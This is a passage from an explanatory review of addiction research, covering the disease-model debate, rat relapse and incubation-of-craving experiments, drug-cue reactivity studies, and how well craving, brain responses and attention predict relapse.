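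This is a serious problem for the surveys, but it could make remission look either more or less common than it is. Someone who is mistakenly diagnosed with past dependence and has no current symptoms counts as remitted, which inflates the rate, while someone who has forgotten a real addiction from their twenties drops out of the calculation, which lowers it. Dawson and colleagues also cite a retest of the NESARC interview with much better agreement, a kappa of 0.74 for lifetime alcohol use disorders, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

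Heilig and colleagues make a stronger point when they note that close to 10% of people with alcohol dependence in NESARC never remitted during the survey. Since 12.5% of the population had been dependent at some time, that is just over 1% of American adults, a small share of drinkers but a very large number of patients.

They also object that Heyman's analysis leaves out opioids. They report that fewer than 30% of surviving opioid users have reached stable abstinence after 10–30 years, and that opioid users die at about 15 times the rate of the general population. But long-term studies of heroin users have mostly recruited through courts and clinics, so these figures may overstate how persistent addiction is, for the reason Satel and Lilienfeld give. American soldiers who became addicted in Vietnam did far better, which may have been largely because they left the country.

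The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest, and neither gives much support to the claim that addiction is chronic in everyone. Heilig and colleagues accept that most people who meet current criteria for a substance use disorder do not follow a chronic relapsing course. DSM-5 requires only two of eleven symptoms, so the diagnosis covers both people with mild, often temporary problems and people who have been severely addicted for decades. Heyman accepts that some people fit the description of a chronic disease.

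### The brain-disease dispute

Heilig and colleagues can accept that addiction is not always chronic and still call it a brain disease. They write that a chronic relapsing course is "neither necessary nor implied" in that description. Influenza, for example, is a disease even though it usually passes within a couple of weeks.

They use "disease" as a practical label for changes in the body's structure or function that seriously impair a person's life. Severe addiction easily fits this definition. Satel and Lilienfeld leave aside whether addiction is a disease and prefer the word "disorder", but they object to the word "brain" in "brain disease". Alan Leshner, a former director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, argued that addiction is a brain disease because it involves changes in the brain. Satel and Lilienfeld reply that learning a language changes the brain too.

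Heyman wants to abandon the medical model altogether. He notes that people who quit often cite money, fear of the law or a desire for their children's respect, and he thinks such reasons fit a view of addiction as choice better than one of compulsion. He also cites experiments in which rats with a long history of cocaine use still preferred saccharin when given a choice between the two.

Heilig and colleagues accept these experiments and add one from 1940, in which chimpanzees normally chose a banana over morphine but chose morphine when in withdrawal. They conclude that addicted people can still choose well much of the time, and that addiction makes harmful choices more likely. Satel and Lilienfeld hold a very similar view, that changes in the brain constrain choice without destroying it.

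The remaining disagreement is mainly about emphasis. Heilig and colleagues admit that brain scans cannot reliably distinguish addicted people from others, and that most imaging studies cannot show whether the differences cause addiction. They still regard the brain as the best place to look for new treatments, while their critics think psychological and social causes matter more to recovery. İçer tries to combine the two views by arguing that addiction is both a chronic, relapsing brain disorder and a disorder of social connection. His paper is a single-author literature review that focuses more on causes and treatments than on how long addiction lasts.

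### Who needs continuing care

The case for continuing care does not depend on whether addiction is called a chronic relapsing disease. McLellan and colleagues report that detoxification alone has poor long-term results, and that the best outcomes occur among patients who stay in methadone programmes or keep attending Alcoholics Anonymous. This comparison has a weakness, because people who are already doing well may be more likely to stay. Randomised trials can address this problem, and their evidence is strongest for medicines that treat opioid addiction.

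Some people benefit from just a few counselling sessions. In a trial described by McLellan and colleagues, Booth and colleagues randomly assigned 4,000 people who injected drugs and had come for an HIV test to receive either the test alone or the test and three counselling sessions. Six months later, 45% of the test-only group were injecting, compared with 20% of the counselling group. The trial is good evidence that treatment can help people who did not ask for it, but six months is too short to show whether they needed more.

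Cunningham and McCambridge accept long-term care for people who relapse repeatedly. They worry that calling every addiction a chronic relapsing disease may draw money away from milder cases and lead doctors and patients to expect failure. They note that researchers do not really understand what distinguishes people who will keep relapsing from those who will recover alone or with a little help. Severity is a useful guide, but a clinician may learn that a patient needs continuing care only after several relapses.

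## Relapse in laboratory animals, and craving that grows with abstinence

Severity helps a clinician predict who will relapse, but it doesn't explain what sets off a relapse on a particular day. To test a possible trigger, an experimenter has to expose some subjects to it and not others, which is hard to justify when it might lead a former user back to heroin. Much of the experimental work on triggers has therefore used rats.

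The standard method begins with self-administration. An experimenter implants a thin tube in a vein in the rat's neck and connects it to a pump, and the rat learns that pressing a lever delivers a drug. Because the rat decides when to take the drug, its pressing gives some indication of how much it wants the drug. In the next stage, extinction, the experimenter disconnects the pump or replaces the drug with salt water, and the rat gradually stops pressing. To test for reinstatement, a return to pressing, the experimenter exposes the rat to a cue, a stressor or a small dose of the drug and counts its presses.

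Pressing delivers no drug during the test. If it did, the first press would give the rat a dose, and the experimenter could not tell whether the later presses were due to the trigger or to that dose.

### An early experiment with cocaine

In an early study, *Reinstatement of Cocaine-Reinforced Responding in the Rat*, de Wit and Stewart (1981) trained five rats to press for cocaine at 1 mg per kilogram of body weight. Each trained rat typically pressed about once every ten minutes. On test days, the rats took cocaine for an hour or two before the experimenters switched off the pump. Pressing then rose for 10–20 minutes before declining. After an hour without cocaine, each rat received a cocaine injection of 0.5, 1 or 2 mg/kg, or nothing.

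All three doses made the rats start pressing again. After the smallest dose, they did most of their pressing in the first ten minutes. After the largest, they took longer to start but kept pressing for the rest of the half hour and pressed more in total. De Wit and Stewart suggested that a rat presses when it can feel some cocaine in its body but not when it has just had a lot, which would also explain the gaps between doses in an ordinary session. On this view, the injection works as a signal by recreating the state in which pressing used to deliver cocaine.

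If that is right, other drugs should reinstate pressing to the extent that they feel like cocaine. De Wit and Stewart tested six of them in cocaine-trained rats:

| Drug injected | Highest median number of presses at any dose | Median after salt water | Length of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphetamine | 56 | 0 | 3 hours |
| Apomorphine | 6 | 0 | 1 hour |
| Morphine | 2 | 0 | 3 hours |
| Heroin | 4.3 | 1.5 | 3 hours |
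| Alcohol | 0 | not given | 30 minutes |
| Methohexital (a barbiturate) | 0 | not given | 1 hour |

The amphetamine result fits well, because animals trained to recognise cocaine tend to respond to amphetamine as if it were cocaine. The opioid results are harder to explain. De Wit and Stewart judged that morphine reinstated pressing and heroin did not, although the two drugs act in much the same way and the rats pressed more after heroin. They discounted the heroin result because the rats spread their presses over the whole three hours and pressed at a similar rate after salt water. Only six rats received the highest heroin dose and two received the lower doses, which is too few to show that the drugs differ.

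A stimulant might also make a rat press more by making it more active. To check this, de Wit and Stewart fitted some chambers with a second lever that did nothing, and the rats largely ignored it. They also gave cocaine, amphetamine and morphine to rats that had learned to press for food, and none increased pressing. The food-trained rats differed from the others in several ways, including their experience with drugs, so the second lever is the better control.

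The experiment with a cue was less convincing. For 12 rats, a tone sounded with every cocaine infusion during training. Seven others heard it at times unrelated to their own infusions. After extinction, 66% of the first group and 28% of the second pressed when they first heard the tone again. On the next two test days, hardly any rats in either group pressed.

Those percentages correspond to eight of 12 rats and two of seven. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six. De Wit and Stewart did find a statistically significant effect in ten of the 12 rats, which pressed 7.3 times on average after the tone and not at all when nothing happened. But they had excluded rats that often pressed when nothing happened, which makes a difference easier to find.

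Later studies found that the effects of cues can last much longer. *Cocaine-predictive stimulus induces drug-seeking behavior and neural activation in limbic brain regions* (Ciccocioppo, Sanna and Weiss, 2001) reports that a stimulus that had signalled cocaine still led rats to seek the drug after several months of abstinence.

De Wit and Stewart's rats had also taken cocaine earlier on the day of the test. In the first two experiments, none went more than about three hours without it before a priming injection. Relapse usually follows a much longer break. *Stress reinstates cocaine-seeking behavior after prolonged extinction and a drug-free period* (Erb, Shaham and Stewart, 1996) reports that both cocaine and foot shock reinstated cocaine seeking, and did so again after another four to six weeks without the drug.

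### Is reinstatement a good model of relapse?

Reinstatement could resemble relapse without having the same causes, and it could help researchers find medicines even if it didn't resemble relapse or share its causes. Epstein, Preston and colleagues (2006), in *Toward a model of drug relapse*, assessed these kinds of validity separately. They thought the procedure modeled triggers adequately, since a small dose of the drug, cues and stress all restart drug seeking in rats, and people also report relapsing after them.

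The resemblance is weaker after that point. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Retrieval-Extinction Procedures in Preventing Relapse* points out that people who relapse get the drug, whereas rats in a reinstatement test do not. The test is therefore closer to going out to look for a drink than to drinking it, and it cannot show whether a person will stop after two beers.

The usual cue test also differs from ordinary life, because experimenters withhold the light or tone that was paired with the drug during extinction and bring it back for the test. The rat has learned that the lever no longer delivers the drug, but it has learned nothing new about the cue. Lay and Khoo argue that the renewed pressing is therefore ambiguous, since the cue may prompt the rat to press or the rat may press to obtain the cue. They also think the test has limited relevance to cue exposure therapy, which presents the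 cues without the drug.

Epstein and colleagues were more doubtful, concluding that researchers had not yet established shared causes, though they thought some critics had gone too far. The same trigger can cause relapse in different ways. A first drink may lead to a second because it recreates a familiar state, as cocaine may have done for de Wit and Stewart's rats. It may also lead to a second because the drinker decides that his attempt to quit has already failed, which has no obvious equivalent in a rat.

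The procedure has a mixed record with medicines. Epstein and colleagues considered it promising for finding medicines against relapse to heroin, nicotine and alcohol. *Animal Models of Drug Relapse and Craving after Voluntary Abstinence* (Fredriksson, Venniro and colleagues, 2021) reports that approved medicines for these addictions reduce drug seeking in rats, but that work with rat relapse models had still not led to an approved new medicine. Most clinical trials of drugs that had worked in rats were negative, including trials of buspirone, N-acetylcysteine and drugs that block corticotropin-releasing factor, a stress peptide.

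A test can give positive results for medicines that work and still be poor at finding new ones. Suppose a laboratory screens 100 compounds, of which five would prevent relapse in people. If the test passes all five but also 38 of the other 95, fewer than one in eight of the compounds that go into clinical trials will work. Checking the test against approved medicines would not reveal this problem, because that check doesn't measure how many ineffective compounds also pass.

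Negative trials are not always a fair test of the rat results. Epstein and colleagues noted that trials of cocaine medicines had mainly measured whether patients used less cocaine, not whether abstinent patients relapsed. A medicine that only prevents relapse could fail such a trial if most patients were still using when it began. That would explain some of the failures, but the rat experiments have led to no approved medicine after decades of use, so the evidence that they predict what will work is still weak.

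### Rats that stop by choice

Fredriksson and colleagues suspect that this poor record is partly due to how the animals stop taking the drug. In the older procedures, the experimenter either extinguishes pressing or keeps the rat in its home cage without the drug. The researchers compare this forced abstinence to inpatient care or a drug-free prison. But many people stop while they could still get the drug, because the consequences of using it have become too serious or because they have found something they value more. Even the man in the residential clinic, who had no access to beer, had presumably chosen to go there.

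Newer procedures give rats a reason to stop. In one, rats learn to press a lever for a drug, and then start getting foot shocks when they press. They press less, although the drug is still available. A day or more later, the experimenter tests whether they seek the drug again without the shocks. Another procedure uses an electric barrier to punish rats for seeking the drug rather than for taking it. Fredriksson and colleagues liken the shocks to the loss of a job, family or friends. The comparison is loose, because the shock comes immediately after the press, while a drinker may lose his job only after years of drinking.

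Other experimenters offer the rat an alternative to the drug, such as the saccharin that rats in Heyman's examples preferred to cocaine. In an experiment by Lenoir and colleagues, described in *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models*, 94% of rats chose saccharin over cocaine after trying both several times. The rats pressed for cocaine and became more active on it, so their preference wasn't due to an ineffective dose. When a rat has nothing else interesting to do, the lack of alternatives may explain its pressing for a drug as much as the drug itself does.

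Venniro and colleagues (2018) used social contact instead of sweet water as the alternative to a drug. *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse* explains that the researchers first housed rats in pairs, then trained one rat from each pair to press a lever for time with a social partner. The rats could later choose between the partner and a drug. According to *Preventing Substance Abuse in Adolescents*, the rats chose the partner more than 90% of the time, even after three weeks of taking methamphetamine and showing signs of addiction.

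Rats that had given up the drug for company later showed little or no sign of craving it, whereas drug seeking grew over time in rats that had the drug taken away. The first group had both chosen to stop and had company, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the choice or the company made the difference.

Later work has extended the social results to other drugs and shown some of their limits. *What does a dollar mean to you?* describes a 2021 study in which rats always chose company over cocaine unless the experimenters delayed the company considerably or punished them for choosing it. In *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, the experimenters used time with young rats as the reward and tested its effect on cocaine and heroin seeking after a period without the drug.

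Delay matters for people too, because a family may take months to trust someone who has stopped using drugs. In contingency management, by contrast, patients receive vouchers or prizes soon after a negative drug test. The rat experiments support the principle of rewarding abstinence promptly, but a companion behind a door is a much simpler reward than most of those that recovery offers, and nothing else in the rat's life competes with it.

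Fredriksson and colleagues conclude that relapse after voluntary abstinence often depends on different brain mechanisms from relapse after extinction or forced abstinence. A drug that blocks reinstatement after extinction might therefore do little for someone who stopped for the sake of their children. This is plausible, but experimenters have yet to show that the newer procedures, which use voluntary abstinence, are better at identifying medicines that work in patients.

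### Drug seeking that increases with time

In the 1980s, clinicians treating cocaine users, including Gawin and Kleber (1986), suggested that cues might provoke more craving as abstinence went on. *Neurobiology of the incubation of drug craving* (2025) traces later animal research back to these observations. Grimm and colleagues found a similar pattern in rats in 2001 and named it incubation of craving. The term now means an increase in cue-triggered drug seeking or craving over weeks of abstinence.

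Knowable Magazine's *What addiction does to the brain*, an interview with the neuroscientist Marina Wolf, describes how her laboratory studies craving in rats. The rats spend six hours a day for ten days in a training box, learning that a nose-poke in a particular hole delivers a drug and turns on a light. They then go back to their home cages, without the drug or the light. After a period of abstinence, they return to the training box for 30–60 minutes. A nose-poke now turns on the light but delivers no drug, and the researchers measure craving by the number of pokes.

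Wolf says the number of pokes rises over the first few weeks of abstinence, stays high and eventually declines. For cocaine, it is highest between one and three months after the last dose. Rats show the same general pattern after taking methamphetamine, opioids, nicotine and alcohol.

Incubation looks like spontaneous recovery, but the rats have not gone through extinction, so they have no earlier decline to recover from. Incubation also takes days or weeks, while spontaneous recovery can appear within minutes when the reward is food.

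Lay and Khoo also report that rats show incubation for appetising food, so the effect can't depend entirely on brain damage from drugs, though drugs may make it stronger or longer-lasting. Some of it may come from going without a reward the animal strongly wants.

The light itself also complicates these tests, because rats will sometimes work just to turn on a light or sound. *Decreased incubation of fentanyl seeking in the absence of proximal drug-paired stimuli* (2025) therefore left out the drug cues. Rats that had learned to press a lever for fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, were tested on days 1, 21 and 30 of withdrawal with the lever but no lights or drug. They tended to press less with each test.

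This suggests that incubation may require the cue, but the experiment has two weaknesses as a test of that idea. The same rats took all three tests, and each test was an extinction session, so they may have pressed less on day 30 because they had learned in the first two that the lever delivered no drug. They also had only ten hours of drug access during training, compared with 60 for Wolf's rats. A stronger experiment would test separate groups of rats on each day, with and without the light, after the same training.

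### What changes in the brain

Wolf's explanation involves glutamate, the chemical that many brain cells use to excite one another. One cell releases glutamate at a synapse, the junction between two cells, and receptors on the second cell respond to it. If the second cell has more receptors, or more powerful ones, the same amount of glutamate has a larger effect. Wolf focuses on synapses in the nucleus accumbens, a region that helps turn signals about rewards into action.

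She suggests that these synapses receive more glutamate while a rat is taking cocaine than during abstinence. When the supply drops, the receiving cells probably compensate by adding calcium-permeable AMPA receptors, which are unusual and very powerful. Cells in many parts of the brain adjust to long periods of low activity in a similar way. When the rat sees the light again and glutamate surges, the strengthened synapses respond more than they would have before, and the rat seeks the drug more vigorously.

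The best evidence for this account comes from experiments that interfere with the receptors. According to Wolf, rats no longer show the raised level of cocaine seeking if experimenters remove the receptors from the synapses or stop glutamate from activating them. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between receptors and nose-pokes, because changing the receptors changes the behaviour.

The receptors explain the plateau in cocaine seeking better than its initial rise. They take a few weeks to appear in the synapses, and cocaine seeking begins to increase before then. They then stay at high levels for months, which fits the long period of high drug seeking. Something else must contribute in the first weeks, and Wolf says researchers have also found changes linked to incubation in other brain regions.

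These receptors also contribute to incubation after methamphetamine and oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. But *Neurobiology of the incubation of drug craving* concludes that the mechanisms differ somewhat between drugs and can depend on whether the rat stopped taking the drug by choice. A medicine that targets these receptors could therefore work for some patients and fail for others. It would also have to act on synapses in the nucleus accumbens without disturbing glutamate elsewhere, which is difficult because much of the brain depends on glutamate.

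It isn't clear how completely the synapses recover. Wolf says brain imaging in people and monkeys suggests some recovery over the first year of abstinence. In rats, better sleep and more stimulating surroundings can reduce drug seeking, and some experiments have linked this to a reversal of synaptic changes. Drug seeking also eventually declines in untreated rats, so at least the behavioural effect is not permanent.

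### Does craving grow in people?

The human evidence depends heavily on the drug. Wolf says researchers have found incubation of cue-triggered craving in people abstaining from cocaine, methamphetamine, nicotine and alcohol. Parvaz and colleagues (2016), for example, reported it in research on cocaine cues. Such studies expose people to reminders of a drug and measure either their reported craving or their brain responses. Wolf thinks the results match the timing in rats, but acknowledges that there is far less research on people.

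Opioids seem to differ from other drugs. *Opioid craving does not incubate over time* (2024), a systematic review, found that drug seeking increased during abstinence in 31 of 44 animal studies. It also collected 20 clinical studies that measured opioid craving over long periods of abstinence, and none found an increase. The review concludes that researchers have little basis for describing the animals' increased drug seeking as increased "craving".

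These findings are easier to compare when set out with what the researchers measured:

| Subjects | What researchers measured | Change during abstinence |
|---|---|---|
| Rats, after cocaine, methamphetamine, opioids, nicotine or alcohol | Responses that turn on a drug cue but deliver no drug | Rises over weeks, stays high, then falls |
| Rats, after fentanyl | Lever presses with no drug cue present | Tended to fall |
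| People abstaining from cocaine, methamphetamine, nicotine or alcohol | Craving or brain response when they encounter drug cues | Rises |
| People in treatment for opioid addiction | Craving over long periods of abstinence | No rise in any of 20 studies |

Part of the disagreement may come from treating cue-triggered craving and everyday craving as the same thing. In her first week without cocaine, a woman might think about it for two hours a day, and a photograph of the drug might raise her craving to 4 out of 10. By her eighth week, she might think about it for only ten minutes a day, but the photograph might raise her craving to 7. A nurse who asked how much she had craved cocaine that day would correctly record an improvement, while a researcher who showed her the photograph would correctly record incubation.

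The fentanyl study's background review gives some support for this distinction. It reports that people tend to crave less over time when there are no drug cues nearby, and more when there are. If the clinical opioid studies mainly asked patients about craving in general, they did not test what the rat experiments test. Methadone or buprenorphine, which some opioid patients take, could also keep craving down while they take it.

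But this probably does not explain the whole difference. The same background review says that opioid-dependent people mostly show no increase in craving, even when researchers present cues. Rats do show incubation after opioids, and after oxycodone it involves the same receptors as after cocaine. So far, the rat model matches the human evidence on several drugs but not on opioids, for which relapse is especially dangerous.

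Incubation is compatible with the timing of relapse, even though people in most treated groups relapse fastest in the first few weeks, when cocaine seeking in rats is still rising. Relapse also depends on withdrawal symptoms and on how often someone encounters the drug. And if the people at highest risk relapse first, the relapse rate among those still abstinent can fall even while each of them reacts more strongly to a cue.

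Wolf finds it "chilling" that treatment programmes often last only a month, because patients then go home just as cue-triggered craving is peaking. Her concern is reasonable for cocaine users and a good argument for continuing support after discharge, but it may not apply to everyone who leaves a clinic. The man who drank two beers had been abstinent for about eight weeks, which falls within the peak period for cocaine seeking in rats, but his craving for beer may have peaked at a different time.

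## Drug cues, craving and automatic drug use

Whether the man's craving for beer had peaked by his third week at home matters only if craving leads to drinking. Researchers study the first step, from cue to craving, by comparing a person's responses to drug cues and neutral cues in cue-reactivity experiments.

*Leveraging meta-regression to test if medication effects on cue-induced craving are associated* (Nieto, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual alcohol experiment. Participants first report how they feel while sensors record measures such as heart rate. They then handle a neutral drink, such as water or juice, followed by an alcoholic one, usually their favourite, and report their craving. Experiments with illegal drugs rely more on pictures. *Cocaine Cues Used in Experimental Research* (Brobbin, Lowry and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 235 studies and found photographs and videos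 were the most common cues. Some researchers instead handed participants drug equipment or had them imagine a scene from a script.

In *Association of Neural Responses to Drug Cues With Subsequent Relapse*, MacNiven, Jensen and colleagues (2018) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to scan 36 patients from a 28-day residential programme for users of cocaine or methamphetamine. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, an indirect measure of brain activity. In each trial, patients saw an abstract shape for two seconds, then a photograph of drugs, food or an everyday object for six seconds. They rated how much they wanted the item on a four-point scale.

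Carter and Tiffany (1999), in *Meta-analysis of cue-reactivity in addiction research*, combined 41 studies of craving and bodily responses. Their effect sizes are in standard deviations, so +1 would mean that responses to drug cues were on average one standard deviation higher than responses to neutral cues:

| Response to drug cues | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Reported craving, all groups | +0.92 |
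| Reported craving, alcohol | +0.53 |
| Reported craving, tobacco, cocaine and heroin | +1.18 to +1.29 |
| Sweating | +0.40 |
| Heart rate | +0.26 |
| Skin temperature | −0.24 |

The effect of drug cues on craving is large, more than twice the size of any bodily effect. A later review of 128 publications on smokers, *A Meta-Analysis of Cue Reactivity in Tobacco Cigarette Smokers* (Betts, Dowd and colleagues, 2021), also found a larger effect on craving (0.71), with smaller or non-significant effects on the body. For cannabis, *Craving cannabis* reports an effect on heart rate of only 0.14, which could easily be due to chance.

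Part of the gap probably comes from how the responses are measured. Heart rate and sweating change for many reasons unrelated to drugs, so a small response to a cue is hard to detect. Craving ratings may be too high, because someone who is handed a glass of their favourite whisky and then asked about craving can guess what the researchers expect. Craving and bodily responses also don't always rise together. *A Scoping Review on Cue Reactivity in Methamphetamine Use Disorder* describes two studies in which changes in craving tracked a measure of heart rate, and two others in which craving was unrelated to the bodily responses.

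### What a cue might do

In the mid-twentieth century, the American psychiatrist Abraham Wikler noticed that former opioid users could start to yawn and sniffle when they talked about drugs, long after withdrawal had ended. He suggested that because they had often gone through withdrawal in the same places and with the same people, those surroundings could now bring on a milder version of it. On this account, a cue makes people feel ill, and they seek the drug for relief.

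Shepard Siegel proposed in the 1970s that the body learns to counteract a drug's effects before the drug is taken. Alcohol lowers body temperature, for example, so a regular drinker's body might start to warm itself at the sight of a glass. If no alcohol follows, this response has nothing to cancel out, and the drinker feels the imbalance as discomfort or craving.

In the third account, drug cues are attractive rather than unpleasant. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) argue that repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system over-responsive in some people. Drug cues then acquire too much "incentive salience", meaning that they draw attention and trigger an urge to get the drug. Robinson and Berridge call this urge "wanting", to distinguish it from "liking", the pleasure of taking the drug. A person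 may want a drug more and more while enjoying it no more than before. They think the dopamine system can stay over-responsive for years after someone stops taking the drug.

Bodily responses to drug cues have not helped researchers choose between these accounts. Nicotine speeds up the heart and cools the skin, so a drug-opposing response should slow the heart and warm the skin. In *The CB1R rs2023239 receptor gene variant significantly affects the reinforcing effects*, smoking cues lowered heart rate more than neutral cues did, as Siegel's account predicts, but they also lowered skin temperature, which the account does not predict. Carter and Tiffany's overall pattern of a faster heart, more sweat and cooler skin looks somewhat like opioid withdrawal, but it also looks like the response of anyone who is alert or making an effort.

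Betts and colleagues found no relation between the effect of cues and the number of cigarettes smoked per day, although all three accounts depend on learning and so might predict stronger responses in heavier smokers. Even light smokers may have already learned the cues fully, since someone who has smoked only five a day for ten years has lit more than 18,000 cigarettes.

Robinson and Berridge's account is harder to test with craving ratings, because they hold that "wanting" can drive drug seeking without conscious craving. MacNiven's patients rated the drug pictures as less wanted than pictures of everyday objects, yet their nucleus accumbens responded more strongly to the drug pictures than it did in people without addiction. This difference might reflect unconscious "wanting", but patients in an abstinence programme also have an obvious reason to deny wanting methamphetamine, and they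 still rated it as more wanted than the comparison group did.

Researchers also disagree about whether the account applies to opioids. Critics cite two scanning studies in which heroin or a similar drug did not raise dopamine in people with long-standing heroin dependence. Robinson and Berridge reply that these people were taking methadone and were scanned a day after a dose, when tolerance could hide the effect. Morphine did raise dopamine in people who had used opioids without being dependent. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that the evidence in humans is thin on both sides.

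### Does craving predict drug use?

Vafaie and Kober (2022) combined 237 studies with 51,788 participants to test whether cues and craving predict later drug use. They reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of drug use are the number of people who use divided by the number who don't, and an odds ratio of 2 means one group's odds are twice another's.

| What researchers measured first | Studies | Odds ratio for later use (95% interval) |
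|---|---|---|
| Exposure to drug cues instead of neutral ones | 34 | 2.28 (1.88–2.76) |
| Bodily or brain response to drug cues | 25 | 2.15 (1.62–2.86) |
| Craving reported after drug cues | 58 | 3.01 (2.50–3.63) |
| Craving reported without cues | 166 | 2.16 (1.98–2.37) |
| All of these together | 237 | 2.05 (1.94–2.15) |

(Each of the four separate figures is higher than the combined one, presumably because the analyses weighted the studies differently.)

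The first row is the best evidence that cues cause drug use, because the researchers chose which cues people saw. They can't assign craving this way, so the craving results could partly reflect something else, such as severe addiction, that increases both craving and use. Many of the outcomes also come from people who had not stopped using. Among people who had been abstinent, the odds ratio across all measures was 1.72. Vafaie and Kober counted any use by these people as relapse, so the figure includes single lapses.

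The true association may be weaker still, because studies that find no association are less likely to be published. When Vafaie and Kober used a method that estimates the results of missing studies, the overall odds ratio fell from 2.05 to 1.31. (Their discussion gives 1.03, apparently an error.) They warn that the method works poorly when studies differ as much as these did, so the lower figure is only a rough indication of how much publication bias could matter.

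Even the higher figures leave a lot of room for error about individuals. Suppose a clinic discharges 200 patients, 100 with high craving and 100 with low craving, and half of the 200 relapse. The clinic predicts relapse for everyone with high craving and abstinence for everyone else. If the odds ratio compares these two groups, the results are:

| Odds ratio | Relapses among 100 with high craving | Relapses among 100 with low craving | Correct predictions |
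|---|---|---|---|
| 1.31 (all measures, adjusted for missing studies) | 53 | 47 | 53% |
| 1.72 (all measures, people previously abstinent) | 57 | 43 | 57% |
| 2.05 (all measures and outcomes) | 59 | 41 | 59% |
| 3.01 (craving after drug cues) | 63 | 37 | 63% |

Suppose a clinic has 200 patients, half of whom will relapse, and it predicts relapse for the 100 with the highest craving. With an odds ratio of 2.05, 59% of its predictions would be correct, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The clinic would wrongly reassure 41 people who go on to relapse and wrongly alarm 41 who don't. Craving may still be worth asking about, because if the clinic can make follow-up calls to only 100 patients, choosing those with high craving would reach 59 of the people who relapse, compared with about 50 if it chose at random.

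*How Long Does Craving Predict Use of Methamphetamine?* (Galloway and Singleton, 2008) cites data on 2,645 smokers who had just quit. A year later, 31% of the quarter with the lowest craving were abstinent, compared with 16% of the quarter with the highest. People with high craving were about half as likely to succeed, but more than two-thirds of those with low craving also failed.

One study followed 691 people in outpatient treatment for methamphetamine dependence. Each week the patients rated their worst craving of the previous day from 0 to 100, and researchers checked for drug use with reports and urine tests. Craving predicted use best in the following week and less well after that. After adjustment for other factors, each extra point raised the probability of use in the next week by 0.28%. If that holds across the whole scale, going from no craving to the worst craving ever would raise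 it by about 28%, somewhat less than the 33% increase for people who had used methamphetamine the week before.

Treatment may weaken the link between craving and use. Galloway and Singleton describe a trial with 449 cocaine users in which craving generally predicted use in the next week, but not among patients who received both individual and group drug counselling, the treatment with the best results. Those patients may have learned not to act on craving. A more recent review, *Psychological factors predicting patients' risk of relapse*, covers 45 studies of people in drug treatment and describes craving only as a potential predictor for some drugs. Drug use at the start of treatment was a clearer predictor, at least for opioids.

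### Brain responses and attention

People may not know how strongly they crave a drug, or may not say, so researchers have looked for predictors of relapse that don't depend on self-report. In MacNiven's study, patients whose nucleus accumbens responded more strongly to drug pictures relapsed sooner, with relapse defined as any stimulant use. Each one-unit increase in response was associated with 2.30 times the hazard of relapse, though the true figure could plausibly be between 1.40 and 3.79.

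After adjusting for age, MacNiven and colleagues used scans to correctly classify 25 of the 33 patients they had data for (75.8%) as relapsed or abstinent three months after discharge. Predicting abstinence for everyone would have been correct for 21 patients (63.6%), four fewer than with the scans.

*Cue-Elicited Brain Activity and Treatment Outcomes in Substance Use Disorders* (Evohr, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) combines 51 fMRI studies, 14 of which related brain responses before treatment to later outcomes. Patients did better if drug cues produced less activity in the insula, a region that registers the state of the body, and in parts of the cingulate cortex, which is involved in attention and control. In another part of the cingulate cortex, more activity went with better outcomes. The nucleus accumbens was not among the regions that predicted outcome, so the pooled studies do not confirm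 MacNiven's result.

These studies were small, with 17 to 87 participants each. Evohr and colleagues found signs of selective reporting for some brain regions and describe their results as a source of hypotheses. Their 14 studies could show only that people with weaker responses do better in general, not that doctors can use a scan to choose a treatment.

An earlier review, *Parameter Space and Potential for Biomarker Development in 25 Years* (2024), gives another reason for caution. It counted 25 studies that used brain responses to drug cues to predict treatment outcomes, and 24 reported a significant association. That proportion is suspiciously high, because even if the association were real in every study and each had an 80% chance of detecting it, at least 24 of the 25 would detect it only about 3% of the time. Researchers who look at many brain regions have many chances to find an association,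 and those who find none may not publish. No such measure is approved for clinical use.

Tests of attention are a cheaper alternative to brain scans. In one test, people name the ink colour of drug-related and neutral words, and slower answers to the drug words suggest that their meaning is distracting. In another, a drug-related picture and a neutral one appear side by side, and then a dot replaces one of them. People who respond faster when the dot replaces the drug picture were probably already looking there.

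*Does Attentional Bias Predict Relapse in Addiction?* found 13 studies that followed people over time, with inconsistent results. Its claim that the larger studies found a link is only partly true. A word test predicted relapse among about 110 people treated for heroin addiction. In a study of 141 smokers, a similar test predicted relapse a week after quitting, but not after one month or three. In another study that began with 141 smokers, a dot test did not predict relapse, with a hazard ratio of 1.00, the value that indicates no effect.

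### Drug use without craving

A smoker on the phone may take out a cigarette and light it without noticing, much as an experienced driver changes gear while talking. In 1990, Tiffany proposed that most practised drug use works like this. After thousands of repetitions, the user has stored the whole sequence of movements as a routine. A familiar cue can start the routine without any decision or craving, and it runs quickly, takes little effort and is hard to stop halfway.

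In Tiffany's theory, craving arises when something blocks automatic drug use. For example, a smoker finds the packet empty, or she has decided to quit and must hold herself back. She now has to think about something she normally does without thinking, and what she calls craving is part of this effort. The effort might also explain why drug cues slightly raise people's heart rates, whatever the drug.

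If this is right, craving and drug use should be only loosely related, because a person may crave most strongly while successfully resisting. Someone could also relapse without craving at all. The man in his neighbour's kitchen may have picked up the glass while talking about something else, and remembered only after the first mouthful that he had stopped drinking.

Galloway and Singleton cite some evidence that people relapse without craving. When researchers asked former residential patients what had caused their first relapse, only 7% named craving, while 21% said they had acted on impulse. In two other studies, 1% and 5% of people who relapsed blamed craving. But the residential patients answered a year after treatment, and someone who gives in to a craving within seconds may well remember it as an impulse. Smokers who record their lapses as they happen often report craving in the minutes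 beforehand.

The weak correlation between craving and use fits Tiffany's theory, but researchers would also find it if craving caused most drug use and their questionnaires measured craving badly. A better test is whether craving takes mental effort. Sayette and Hufford (1994) found that smokers reacted more slowly to a signal when exposed to smoking cues. This supports Tiffany's theory, although an attractive cue could distract people without interrupting any routine.

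The theory of automatic drug use works best when the drug is within reach. A former heroin user who relapses after six months may have to find money, call someone and cross town, and it's hard to do all of that without noticing. Preparing and injecting the drug could still be automatic.

### Habits, goals and low mood

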